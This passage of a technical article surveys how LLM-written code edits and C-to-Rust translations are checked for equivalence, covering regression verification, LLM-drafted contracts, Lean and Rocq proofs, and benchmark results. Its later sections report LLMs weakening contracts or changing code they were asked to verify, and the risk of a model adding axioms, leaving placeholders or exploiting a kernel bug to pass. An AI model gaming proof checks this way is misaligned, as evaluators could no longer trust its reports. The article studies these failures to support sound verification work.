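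Kim and colleagues confirmed only three incorrect translations, and neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of them. One translation differs from the C code when a string is longer than about four billion characters. The C code stores the length in a 32-bit integer, so it processes only three characters of a string that has 2³² + 3. The Rust version stores the same wrong length but loops over the whole string, runs past the end of its array and stops with an error. The other two translations differ from the C code only when the computer runs out of memory, a difference many evaluators would accept.

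There were so few real errors that most alarms from any imperfect tool would have been false. On a weaker model's translations, a larger share of the alarms would probably be real. Neither tool validated any of the three incorrect translations, but three cases are too few to show how often a validated translation is wrong.

### Regression verification

The array harness analyses the code that the two functions share twice, which is wasteful when an edit changes only a few lines of a large program. Regression verification uses the similarity between the versions to make the proof easier.

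Sayedoff and Strichman describe a tool called RVT that does this. It starts with functions that call no others and tries to prove that the old and new versions of each are equivalent. If it succeeds, it replaces all calls to either version with the same uninterpreted function, a placeholder whose only known property is that equal arguments give equal results. The solver then never has to analyse the original function's body again.

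RVT treats recursion in the same way and turns loops into recursive functions first. Suppose an LLM makes a small change to a function that adds the integers from 1 to n:

- The old version returns 0 if n ≤ 0, and otherwise n + old(n−1).
- The new version returns 0 if n < 1, and otherwise new(n−1) + n.

RVT assumes that the inner calls agree and replaces both with the placeholder U(n−1). The resulting code has no loops or recursive calls, so CBMC can check it without a bound on n. It has to show that n + U(n−1) equals U(n−1) + n, which is trivial. By induction, the two versions agree for every n on which both halt.

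This works only if both versions make their inner calls with the same arguments. Sayedoff and Strichman discuss two ways of computing Fibonacci numbers. One calls itself on n−1 and n−2, and the other calls itself on n−2 and n−3. Expanding the first version's call on n−1 once produces calls on n−2 and n−3, and the two versions then match. Their extension of RVT finds such expansions automatically. No expansion can match a function that sums an array from the front with one that sums it from the back. The scan and the binary search have the same problem because they visit the elements in different orders. Regression verification is therefore much better suited to local edits than to a change of algorithm.

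### A partial contract for the old function

RVT can replace a called function with a placeholder only if the old and new versions of the function are equivalent, so it can't do this for a function that the edit was meant to fix. In July 2026, Charalambous and colleagues published a method that needs only a partial description of the old function, written by an LLM.

Their example is the box-shrinking fix from earlier, which changes only the height, while the caller reads only the width. The LLM proposes a contract for the old function, with three parts:

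- The function requires two valid pointers, one to the original box and one to the result.
- It may change only the result's width and height.
- Afterwards, the result's width equals the original width minus two.

The contract doesn't constrain the height. ESBMC then makes two checks. The first, called enforcement, tests whether the old function always satisfies the contract. The second replaces the old function with the contract and compares every output the contract allows with the new function's output. For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the contract allows a width of 8 and any height, while the new code returns a width of 8 and a height of 4. The widths match in every case, so the second check passes.

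To show soundness, let f be the old function, g the new one, and C(x) the set of outputs the contract allows on input x.

1. Enforcement shows that every output of f on x belongs to C(x).
2. The comparison shows that every output in C(x) agrees with every output of g on x, as far as the caller can observe.
3. The actual output of f is one of the outputs in C(x), so it agrees with the output of g.

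The argument doesn't rely on the LLM writing a correct contract. If the LLM had written "minus one" instead of "minus two", enforcement would fail, and the tool would ask the LLM to try again. A contract that is true but too vague can only cause a false alarm. For instance, "the width gets smaller" would allow a width of 9, and the model checker would report a mismatch with the new function's 8 even though the old function never returns 9.

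If no input can meet a contract's requirements, the contract would pass enforcement without any real test. The tool checks for this and reports the result as inconclusive.

Charalambous and colleagues state three assumptions. The first is that the model checker is sound. The second is that enforcement catches every write outside the locations the contract lists, even when two pointers refer to the same memory. The third is that both versions halt on the inputs the proof covers, so the guarantee excludes edits that introduce an infinite loop. The tool also compares the versions only on inputs where the old version runs without errors such as out-of-bounds accesses or arithmetic overflow.

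A contract doesn't have to be much stronger than the caller requires. After the LLM wrote contracts for a collection of small C programs, the researchers asked it to strengthen them. With Claude Opus 4.8, 18 of the 20 contracts the tool could compare were no stronger than before.

### Results on EqBench-C

To test the comparison itself, Charalambous and colleagues used EqBench-C, the C part of a public benchmark for equivalence checkers. It has 272 program pairs, 147 labelled equivalent and 125 labelled non-equivalent. They first ran ESBMC without contracts, using k-induction and a limit of five minutes per query. They then tried contracts only on the pairs left undecided.

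| Method | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| Adding contracts from Claude Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| Adding contracts from Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| Adding contracts from Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

The checker rarely accepted a wrong pair, but it left most pairs undecided. Without contracts, it reached a verdict on only 26% of them.

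Some of the apparent false alarms were errors in the benchmark. Charalambous and colleagues found nine pairs that EqBench-C labels equivalent although the programs behave differently, and reported them to the benchmark's maintainers. The single false acceptance is a pair whose programs agree on every input for which the old program halts, which satisfies the tool's definition of equivalence but not full equivalence.

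The contracts increased the number of decided pairs but added no correct proofs of equivalence for any of the three models. Those from Claude Opus 4.8 led to 35 further verdicts, of which 9 were real differences and 26 were false alarms. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method is safe, but does not show that contracts make equivalence easier to prove. EqBench-C also consists of small constructed programs, whereas the method is meant to save work in large ones, where a single contract can serve many callers.

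The current tool can also miss calls made through function pointers or macros, and the only side effects it compares are writes through pointer parameters. If an edit changes a global variable, the evaluator has to add that variable to the comparison by hand.

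## Proving equivalence in a theorem prover

A bounded model checker can show that the scan and `leftmost`, the corrected search, agree on every array up to a chosen length. A theorem prover can show that they agree on arrays of any length. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that no iteration can make false. The invariant holds however many times the loop runs, so the proof doesn't have to follow the iterations one at a time. A person or an LLM has to find the invariant, which is difficult.

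In Lean, the evaluator writes both functions as definitions and then states what to prove, for example:

```lean
theorem leftmost_eq_scan (a : Array Int) (x : Int)
    (h : Sorted a) : leftmost a x = scan a x
```

The theorem covers every `x` and every sorted array `a`. The proof follows, and Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks each step.

### The invariant of the corrected search

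`leftmost` narrows down a range of positions from lo to hi. Its invariant has three parts:

- 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n.
- Every element before position lo is smaller than x.
- Every element from position hi onward is at least x.

Searching [2, 5, 5, 9] for 5 shows the invariant at work:

| Moment | lo | hi | Known to be below 5 | Known to be at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | nothing | nothing |
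| After checking position 2 | 0 | 2 | nothing | positions 2 and 3 |
| After checking position 1 | 0 | 1 | nothing | positions 1 to 3 |
| After checking position 0 | 1 | 1 | position 0 | positions 1 to 3 |

The loop ends with lo = hi = 1, which is the first position holding a 5. The general proof has four steps:

1. At the start, lo is 0 and hi is n. No elements lie before position 0 or from position n onward, so the invariant holds.
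2. Suppose it holds and lo < hi. Then lo ≤ mid < hi. If a[mid] < x, everything up to mid is also smaller than x because the array is sorted, so the code can safely set lo to mid + 1. Otherwise everything from mid onward is at least x, and the code can safely set hi to mid.
3. When the loop ends, lo = hi. Everything before lo is smaller than x and everything from lo onward is at least x. If x is in the array, its first occurrence is therefore at lo. If a[lo] is larger than x, or lo = n, then x is absent.
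4. Each iteration makes hi − lo smaller. It can't fall below 0, so the loop ends.

None of these steps depends on a particular n, so the proof covers every length. The fourth step is needed to show that the loop ends. If the code set lo to mid instead of mid + 1, the invariant would still hold, but an iteration with lo = 0, hi = 1 and a[0] < x would change nothing and the loop would run forever. A termination proof in Lean uses a quantity that shrinks on every call, as Amrollahi and colleagues explain.

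The scan needs a simpler invariant, that no element before i equals x, so it also returns the first position holding x, or −1 if there is none. Each input has only one such result, so the two functions always agree.

The LLM's original binary search can't be proved equivalent to the scan. It returns mid as soon as a[mid] = x, and matching the scan would require that no element before mid equals x. The invariant guarantees this only for elements before lo. If the evaluator adds the assumption that x occurs at most once, the proof succeeds. Without that assumption, a goal remains unproved, which could mean that the edit is wrong or just that nobody has found the proof. The evaluator can prove that the two functions differ by having Lean compute both results for [5, 5, 9].

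### Proofs about the wrong kind of integer

`Int` in the theorem above is Lean's type for whole numbers of any size, which can't overflow. If `leftmost` computed its midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, like the first binary search, Lean would still accept the same proof. In C, that sum can overflow, and Java's standard library had this bug for nearly a decade, according to Amrollahi and colleagues.

To avoid the problem, the evaluator can either define the functions with fixed-width integers that wrap around as the machine's do, or keep the unbounded integers and also prove that every intermediate result fits. The second option is easy for `leftmost` as written, because the invariant implies that hi − lo, mid and mid + 1 all lie between 0 and n, and n fits in an `int` by definition.

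Andrews and Zhang (2026) took the first approach in *Formalizing CPython*, where they had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean. The copy of the function that counts the elements of a range uses addition and subtraction operations that wrap around at 2⁶⁴, like C's unsigned arithmetic.

### Relational proofs

The proof for the array search describes what each function computes and shows that the descriptions match. This approach suits an edit that replaces the algorithm. When an edit keeps most of the structure, a relational proof is usually easier. It pairs up parts of the two programs and states what relation holds between them, without describing what either program computes.

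*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gives a small example. One program runs x := x + 1 and the other runs y := y + 2. If y = 2x before they run, then y = 2x afterwards, because y + 2 = 2(x + 1). A claim like this is a relational judgment. It consists of two pieces of code, a relation between their starting states and a relation between their final states. The judgment is true if, from any related starting states, either both pieces run forever or both finish in states that satisfy the second relation. A complete proof therefore establishes full equivalence, including termination.

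A proof can chain two judgments if the relation established by the first implies the relation required by the second. For a pair of loops, the proof needs a relation that holds each time both programs reach the top of their loops and that is preserved when each loop runs one iteration.

Finding that relation is the hard part. One test pair computes a row of pixels in a picture of the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel, the code repeatedly updates two numbers, x and y, starting from 0. The original resets them to 0 at the end of a pixel if another pixel follows, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the next pixel. The two versions are equivalent, but they hold different values of x and y between one pixel and the next. In one run, at the second visit to the top of the loop, x is 0 in the original and still 5 in the optimised version.

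Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged the versions equivalent and explained why in plain English. Claude claimed that x and y are equal every time the loop starts a new pixel, which is false at that second visit. GPT-6.1 Sol stated that every pixel starts from 0 in both versions, but its argument also depends on how x and y are related between the two resets, which it didn't say. The correct relation treats three cases separately: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last one. Claude found this relation when it had to write a proof that a program could check.

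### Five models and 200 equivalent pairs

Wang, Miltner and Chen tested five models on 100 equivalent pairs of programs in each of two small invented languages. Both languages use unfamiliar symbols for arithmetic, and one also reverses conditions, so that a loop runs while its condition is false. The median pair has 42 statements across its two programs. For each pair, the models gave a verdict with an informal explanation and, separately, a relational proof in a plain text format.

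| Model | Correct verdict | Proof accepted without feedback | Proof accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% |
| All five | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% |

In 377 of the 1,000 cases, a model gave the right verdict but its first proof failed. The proofs are much better evidence of understanding than the verdicts, because every pair was equivalent and a model could have scored 100% on verdicts by always answering "equivalent".

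With feedback, a model could correct a malformed proof up to three times, fill in steps it had left out, and revise the whole proof twice after seeing which steps had failed. Some of the improvement is just better formatting, since the checker couldn't parse 170 of the 436 proofs that failed at first.

An accepted proof could leave claims as assumptions, which the SMT solver cvc5 then checked, so the model didn't necessarily prove everything itself. In the proofs accepted without feedback, assumptions covered 16.3% of the statements for GPT-6.1 Sol but 94.1% for Qwen3.8-27B. In 50 of its 80 accepted proofs, Qwen left everything to the solver.

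The solver unrolls loops only up to a limit, so a proof that relies on it to handle a loop has the same weakness as a bounded model check. The test set also contains only pairs that the solver had already validated. The experiment therefore shows that recent models can often write a checkable argument for equivalence, but it doesn't show whether they can do so for pairs that a solver can't validate.

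The models also judged individual claims from their own proofs. Their verdicts matched the solver's on 98.8% of the claims, mostly because nearly all the claims were true. They accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, so an LLM's approval of its own proof can't replace a checker.

### 519 translations from C to Rust

R2C2, the tool by Kim and colleagues, proves in Rocq that an LLM's Rust translation refines the original C program for any number of loop iterations. Both languages compile to LLVM IR, so R2C2 compares the two programs in that form.

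Even there, the two programs can store the same data differently. One example copies an array of integers, sorts the copy and looks for equal neighbours. The C version has a pointer to the first integer, while the Rust version has a `Vec`, a record containing a pointer, a length and a capacity. R2C2 treats both as ways of storing the same list. It also describes library functions in terms of lists, so the C and Rust sorting functions can both be described as "sorts the list", even though they take different arguments. The proof starts with the same list in both programs and shows that they finish with the same answer.

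Kim and colleagues proved in advance the part that is the same for every translation, which is most of the proof. For each new translation, an AI agent has to prove only the remaining part, by stepping through both programs together. Rocq checks the result, so nobody has to trust the agent. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an LLM hallucinates when writing any kind of proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the LLM has to try again.

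R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct (93.6%) and found valid counterexamples for the three incorrect ones described in the previous section. It produced neither a proof nor a valid counterexample for the other 30 (5.8%).

With GPT-6.1 Sol, a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. That is cheap compared with paying an expert, but each of these programs has only one public function. Kim and colleagues also applied R2C2 to QOI, a small image compression library that reads and writes files. More capable models proved complex programs faster but cost more.

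### Compiler rewrites in Lean

Trivet, by Liao and colleagues, checks small rewrites of LLVM code. It proved all 74 valid rewrites correct, refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones, and left the last undecided.

Trivet can prove more general claims than the SMT-based tool Alive2. An SMT solver requires a fixed number of bits for each integer, so a proof for 32 bits doesn't cover 64. Lean can treat the width as an unknown, so one proof covers every width. Trivet settled 60 loop-free rewrites with unknown widths. It also settled 27 of 28 rewrites containing loops, without a limit on iterations, but it supports only a restricted class of loops.

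Trivet tries to prove each rewrite correct and to refute it at the same time. For the proof, ordinary code generates a template that splits the claim into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur, and an LLM fills in the cases that need reasoning. For example, the rewrite from earlier replaces (x / y) · y ≤ x with "true". The template can prove the case y = 0 by itself because the original is undefined there, so the LLM only has to prove the inequality for y > 0.

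To refute a rewrite, the LLM proposes an input and, where necessary, a width. Another template turns the proposal into a Lean proof that the rewrite is wrong. A bad guess can't produce a false alarm because the proof fails, and the LLM then has to propose another input.

Liao and colleagues compared Trivet with an LLM that wrote the proofs without templates. On rewrites that both could settle, the templates reduced the mean time by 75.9% and the mean cost by 88%. The templates also made 26 more proofs possible. An evaluator who expects to check many similar edits could save a lot of time and money by building such templates first, but they may not be worth the effort for a single edit.

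### When most programs could be neither proved nor refuted

An earlier experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues gave far worse results. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write Lean functions for tasks from Verina and VeriBench, two benchmarks that include formal specifications. If a function passed the task's tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If those failed, the model had another 50 attempts to prove that the function didn't meet it.

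| Outcome | Claude, Verina | Claude, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Passed the tests but proved incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved nor refuted | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Failed Lean's type check | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Total | 189 | 153 | 189 | 153 |

Of the 382 functions that passed their tests, 316 (83%) ended with no proof of either equivalence or non-equivalence. Amrollahi and colleagues think most of these were probably correct, but the lack of refutations can't confirm this, because the models may have failed to find counterexamples.

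It would be a mistake to read the jump from 17% proved here to 94% for R2C2 as a measure of progress, because the tasks differ in several ways:

- Amrollahi and colleagues asked for proofs that a new function meets a separate specification. R2C2 compares a translation with the program it came from, and the two often follow similar steps.
- R2C2 and Trivet supply much of the proof in advance. The models in the earlier experiment had to write the whole proof, with only Lean's error messages to guide them.
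- Each reply in the earlier experiment could contain at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a difficult proof. Wang, Miltner and Chen allowed at least 128,000.
- The newer experiments use newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The older result is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to give a model only code and a specification, but it is poor evidence of what current models can do with a well-designed tool.

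### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Before LLMs, proofs about real software took a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. seL4 has proofs of functional correctness and security that extend down to the binary code the processor runs.

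Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a far larger project with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that feed generated inputs to a library. Each proof shows that one of these programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

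OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes.

This property differs from the one proved for seL4 and is mostly weaker. A library can return wrong answers without crashing, and the LLM's faulty binary search could be proved never to crash. However, the proofs also cover failed assertions. A fuzz test could call the scan and the edited search on the same array and assert that the results match, as the harness for the model checker did. In principle, the same method would then prove the two functions equivalent for all inputs up to the size limit. At four bytes per element, 64 MB holds an array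 of about 16 million integers, far longer than a bounded model checker could handle.

### What must still be trusted

A checked proof means that nobody has to read the proof itself. Several other things still have to be right.

The most important part is the theorem statement, including the definitions it uses. If `Sorted` in the Lean theorem accidentally meant "strictly increasing", the original binary search would pass. The next section covers how to write and check such statements, but even an accurate theorem may not be the one an evaluator needs. A presentation by Lean's developers (2026) describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original data. This property is valuable, but it doesn't establish equivalence. A new version could produce different compressed files from the C library, or even leave the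 data uncompressed, and still satisfy it.

An evaluator must also check that the LLM has proved the intended theorem, because it could alter a definition, add an axiom that makes the proof easier, or leave in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Liao and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if it passes Lean's kernel, contains no placeholders, uses only Lean's standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and both programs unchanged. These checks are easy to automate, and any evaluator who uses LLM-written proofs should run them.

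The kernel could have a bug. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider that an LLM may have exploited one. Rechecking an important proof with a second, independent kernel, such as nanoda (written in Rust) or lean4lean (written in Lean), makes an undetected error much less likely. The proofs in the study by Wang, Miltner and Chen require trust in more software, because they depend on the researchers' own rule checker and on cvc5.

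A proof applies to the code in the prover, which may differ from the code that runs. If a person or an LLM copied the C functions into Lean by hand, a mistake in the copy can make the proof worthless. Automatic conversion helps, but the Ethereum Foundation lists the conversion software among the components that must be trusted. Before any proof begins, Andrews and Zhang run each Lean copy and the real Python function on the same tens of thousands of inputs, and a second AI agent later reviews the work. Their proofs cover every input to the copy, but the evidence that the copy matches the Python function still comes from shared test inputs.

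Compilers also have bugs, so a proof about source code can hold while the compiled program misbehaves. Proving facts about the compiled binary, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles adds that it avoids modeling each programming language separately. R2C2's proofs apply to LLVM IR, so they don't cover the final stages of compilation.

Verifying binaries instead requires trusting a model of the processor and the operating system. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't directly cover builds of those libraries for an ordinary PC. The trusted part can still be small compared with the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof,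 which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. People could review those 26,000 lines with serious effort.

Bugs can also occur in surrounding code that nobody verified. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on a tester who used Claude to look for bugs in a program that had Lean proofs. The tester found no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million executions, but did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Running the finished program on shared test inputs is therefore still worthwhile after a proof, because those runs also exercise the compiler, the runtime and the real machine.

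## What has to be specified, and who writes it

A proof that edited code is equivalent to a reference program doesn't need the full specification that a proof of correctness does, because the reference program takes its place. In the Lean theorem from the previous section, `leftmost a x = scan a x`, the right answer for every valid input is whatever `scan` returns, so the theorem doesn't have to define what it means to search an array.

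To prove `leftmost` correct without the scan, someone has to write down what the result r should be:

```
(r == -1  and  a[i] != x for every i from 0 to n-1)
or
(0 <= r < n  and  a[r] == x  and  a[i] != x for every i from 0 to r-1)
```

This specification is short but easy to get wrong. Without the last condition, the LLM's first binary search also passes. Shortening it to "r is −1 or a[r] equals x" is worse, because a function that always returns −1 would then count as correct. An equivalence proof avoids these mistakes.

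### What an equivalence proof still needs

Somebody still has to supply the preconditions, the outputs to compare, a model of every library function and outside system that the code relies on, and a formal semantics, which defines mathematically what each construct in the programming language does. The preconditions and the outputs to compare come from the comparison rule.

R2C2, the tool by Kim and colleagues for checking Rust translations of C code, supplies much of the required specification. It adapts an existing formal model of LLVM IR for its semantics and comes with models of 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones. A program that calls any other library function may need a new model. R2C2 compares return values and the final contents of any memory passed in by pointer.

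The user chooses preconditions such as "this integer is positive" or "this list is not empty" from a short list. Kim and colleagues did this by hand for all 519 of their programs. The list doesn't include "this array is sorted", so R2C2 can't yet prove that a Rust version of `leftmost` matches the scan in C. The two differ on unsorted arrays such as [7, 5]. Kim and colleagues expect that allowing arbitrary conditions would not be difficult.

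The model of the environment can also change the result. Two of the three incorrect translations that R2C2 found go wrong only when the computer runs out of memory. Both would have passed under a model in which memory never runs out.

In a large project, modelling everything that the edited code calls is usually impractical. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each unchanged function with an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. One example is a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cut off part of a histogram. The repaired code calls an existing function to get the points of the curve, and the axiom states that this function returns all of them when simplification is off. If the function dropped a point, the proof would still succeed and the plot could still be cut off. *SWE-Proof* therefore relies partly on testing. It fuzzes the real function and rejects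 the axiom if any input violates it.

### The demands of each method

For the array search, each method needs the following:

| Method | What a person must write | What the tool supplies | What goes wrong if part is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | A generator of sorted arrays that often repeat values, a test for equal results, a time limit | Runs of both functions with the real compiler, libraries and processor | Without repeated values, the faulty edit passes. Without sorting, [7, 5] causes a false alarm. |
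| SMT solver | Formulas for both functions, the `sorted` condition, `r1 != r2` | The rules of 32-bit arithmetic, the search for a counterexample | Without `sorted`, the solver rejects even the corrected search. |
| Bounded model checker | A harness with assumptions and an assertion, a maximum length, loop bounds | The translation of C into formulas, including memory | Without unwinding assertions, a low bound can hide every array of length three. |
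| Theorem prover, equivalence | Definitions of both functions, `Sorted`, the theorem, the proof | The rules of logic, a check of every step | If the definitions leave out the 32-bit limit, an overflow goes unnoticed. |
| Theorem prover, correctness | A definition of the new function, `Sorted`, a separate statement of the right result, the proof | The rules of logic, a check of every step | Without the condition that no earlier element equals x, the first binary search passes. |

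Testing requires most of the same specifications, but they are easier to overlook. The input generator acts as the precondition, and the equality check determines which outputs count. Tests can contain models of the environment too. A tester who replaces a payment service with a stand-in that accepts every card is assuming that payments never fail. A semantics of the language is the only thing a tester never has to supply, because the compiler and the processor determine what the code does.

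Much of the input a proof tool needs only helps it find the proof. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that appends an element to a linked list. Its 16 lines of code need 34 lines of loop invariants, lemmas and other hints before the verifier VeriFast can check it. An LLM can write these hints unsupervised, but a person has to review the preconditions, the axioms and the choice of outputs to compare.

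### How well LLMs write specifications

LLMs can also draft the parts that need review. Their measured success varies enormously between studies, partly because it is hard to judge a specification automatically. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, a study from August, gave six LLMs a description and a reference solution for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks and asked for specifications in Rocq. Each specification went through four checks:

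1. It has to compile.
2. An LLM has to prove that the specification accepts one correct pair of input and output.
3. The LLM has to prove the same for all the other correct pairs, of which there are about 755 per task.
4. The LLM must fail to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs, which come from mutants of the reference solution.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed all four checks on 46 tasks (28.05%), and GPT-5 came second with 25 (15.2%). These low rates reflect the prover's limits as much as the quality of the specifications. Experts wrote and reviewed a specification for every task, and only 50 of those (30.5%) passed.

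Every specification that reached the fourth check passed it, for all six models. Perhaps none of the specifications was too weak, but the check was also lenient, because the LLM could judge without proof that a specification ruled out a wrong output.

Yang and colleagues then compared the LLMs' specifications with the experts'. The best model's specification had passed for 59 tasks, and the experts' specification had also passed for 29 of these. The LLM proved the two equivalent in 9 of the 29 cases (31.0%). In 3 cases it proved only that one implied the other, and in the remaining 17 it proved neither direction. The 69% without a proof of equivalence can't all be counted as wrong, because Yang and colleagues inspected the 3 cases proved in one direction by hand and found that the specifications were equivalent in all of them.

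Agents that can use Lean's tools while they work appear to do much better. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three such agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. With some guidance in the prompt, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for 157 tasks (97.5%). The agent itself judged whether the specifications were valid, although the researchers looked through its work for errors. It could prove only 56 of the specifications equivalent to the benchmark's human-written ones.

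The main reason was that the human-written specifications were often wrong. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. The software that scores specifications can fail too. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined results on Verina and found that 357 of 469 recorded failures (76.1%) involved errors in the test harness.

LLMs write worse specifications when the code they see is faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests, each with its task description. The models had to write a specification for checking each program and were not told that the code was wrong. Verification should fail if the specification matches the task.

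Each model produced a specification that matched the task for only about a quarter of the programs. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 26.0%, but the automatic classifier couldn't judge another 303 of its specifications, so the true share may be higher. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off.

A faulty program passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (6.8%). In 111 of these cases, the specification repeated the program's mistake. Such copying happens easily, as one task with a correct program shows. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, the number of cells in a figure that grows step by step. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that same formula. The proof succeeded immediately, but it only compared the formula with itself.

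An evaluator can prevent this by having the LLM write the specification from the reference program and the task description, without seeing the edit. In an equivalence check, the evaluator wants the specification to copy the reference's behaviour.

### When the LLM can change the code or the claim

The June 2026 VeriFast study by Fan and colleagues measured how often LLMs change what they are supposed to prove. It covered 303 C functions in 60 programs, some with concurrency or complicated memory structures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each received every function in three versions and had to add whatever VeriFast needed to verify it. The versions differed in how they described the function's contract (its precondition and the result it must guarantee).

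The models were free to edit both the code and the contract. Of the 2,727 outputs, 246 (9.0%) changed the code's behaviour or broke it. In 143 of these the code no longer compiled, for instance because the LLM had invented a header file. Another 102 contained small changes in behaviour, such as an added or deleted if-statement. Fan and colleagues also compared each final contract with the original one:

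| Form of the original contract | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal, with extra detail for the verifier | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 2,375 (87%) | 146 (5%) | 116 (4%) | 90 (3%) |

Nearly all the weakening happened when the contract was in plain English. Some of those cases are debatable, because English descriptions are ambiguous and the reviewers' agreement about contracts was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All three models are old, so current rates may be quite different.

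VeriFast verified 855 of the outputs (31.4%), but only 11.4% of those for functions whose main difficulty was a loop. Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failing outputs by hand and counted 1,652 errors, only 6% of which were logical mistakes in the specifications. The rest were compilation errors and missing or misplaced hints, such as a step identifying the part of memory the function was using.

Freezing the code and the contract prevents silent changes to either. Fan and colleagues consider this too restrictive in general, because some programs can't be verified until someone edits the code or strengthens the contract. Their objection hardly applies to an equivalence check, where both programs and the claim are fixed from the start and the LLM only has to find the proof.

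### Six bugs from SWE-bench

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests. They support this partly with six real bugs from SWE-bench, all in code that had passed the projects' own test suites. For each bug, they wrote Lean versions of the faulty and repaired code, along with a property the code should have. They proved that the repaired version always has the property and found an input on which the faulty version violates it.

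| Project and function | Property that the code should have | Input on which the old code fails |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy, classifying equations | An equation labelled as a sum of equal even powers has the same exponent in every term | x⁴ + y² = c |
| SymPy, generating derangements | No element of the new order is in its original position | [1, 0], with [1, 0] as the proposed new order |
| scikit-learn, logistic regression | When fitting resumes from earlier weights c, the two rows of starting weights are −c and c | c = [1] |
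| scikit-learn, lasso regression | The fitted weights form a list, even for one feature | One target and one feature |
| Astropy, detecting FITS image files | If the caller gives a file path, only the file's extension decides the answer | A path with the wrong extension, along with an object that looks like FITS data |
| Astropy, combining masks | Combining two datasets always gives a valid result | Only the first dataset has a mask |

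A derangement is a reordering that moves every element. SymPy's old code compared each proposed order with the sorted input instead of the actual input. These are the same when the input is sorted, so only unsorted inputs reveal the bug. Given [1, 0], the old code accepted [1, 0] itself, even though no element had moved.

The specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines of Lean, but each covers only the property that the bug violated. For example, a derangement filter that rejected every order would satisfy its specification. The one for masks requires only that the operation doesn't fail, so a patch that returned the wrong mask would pass. Amrollahi and colleagues say they kept the specifications narrow deliberately, and that anyone who needs further checks can add them. They chose the six for clarity from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that didn't hold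 in the rest of the project.

The comparison with tests is also less impressive because Amrollahi and colleagues wrote the specifications after the bugs were known, while the test suites that missed them were older. SWE-bench tasks also include newer tests, added with the fix, that fail on the old code.

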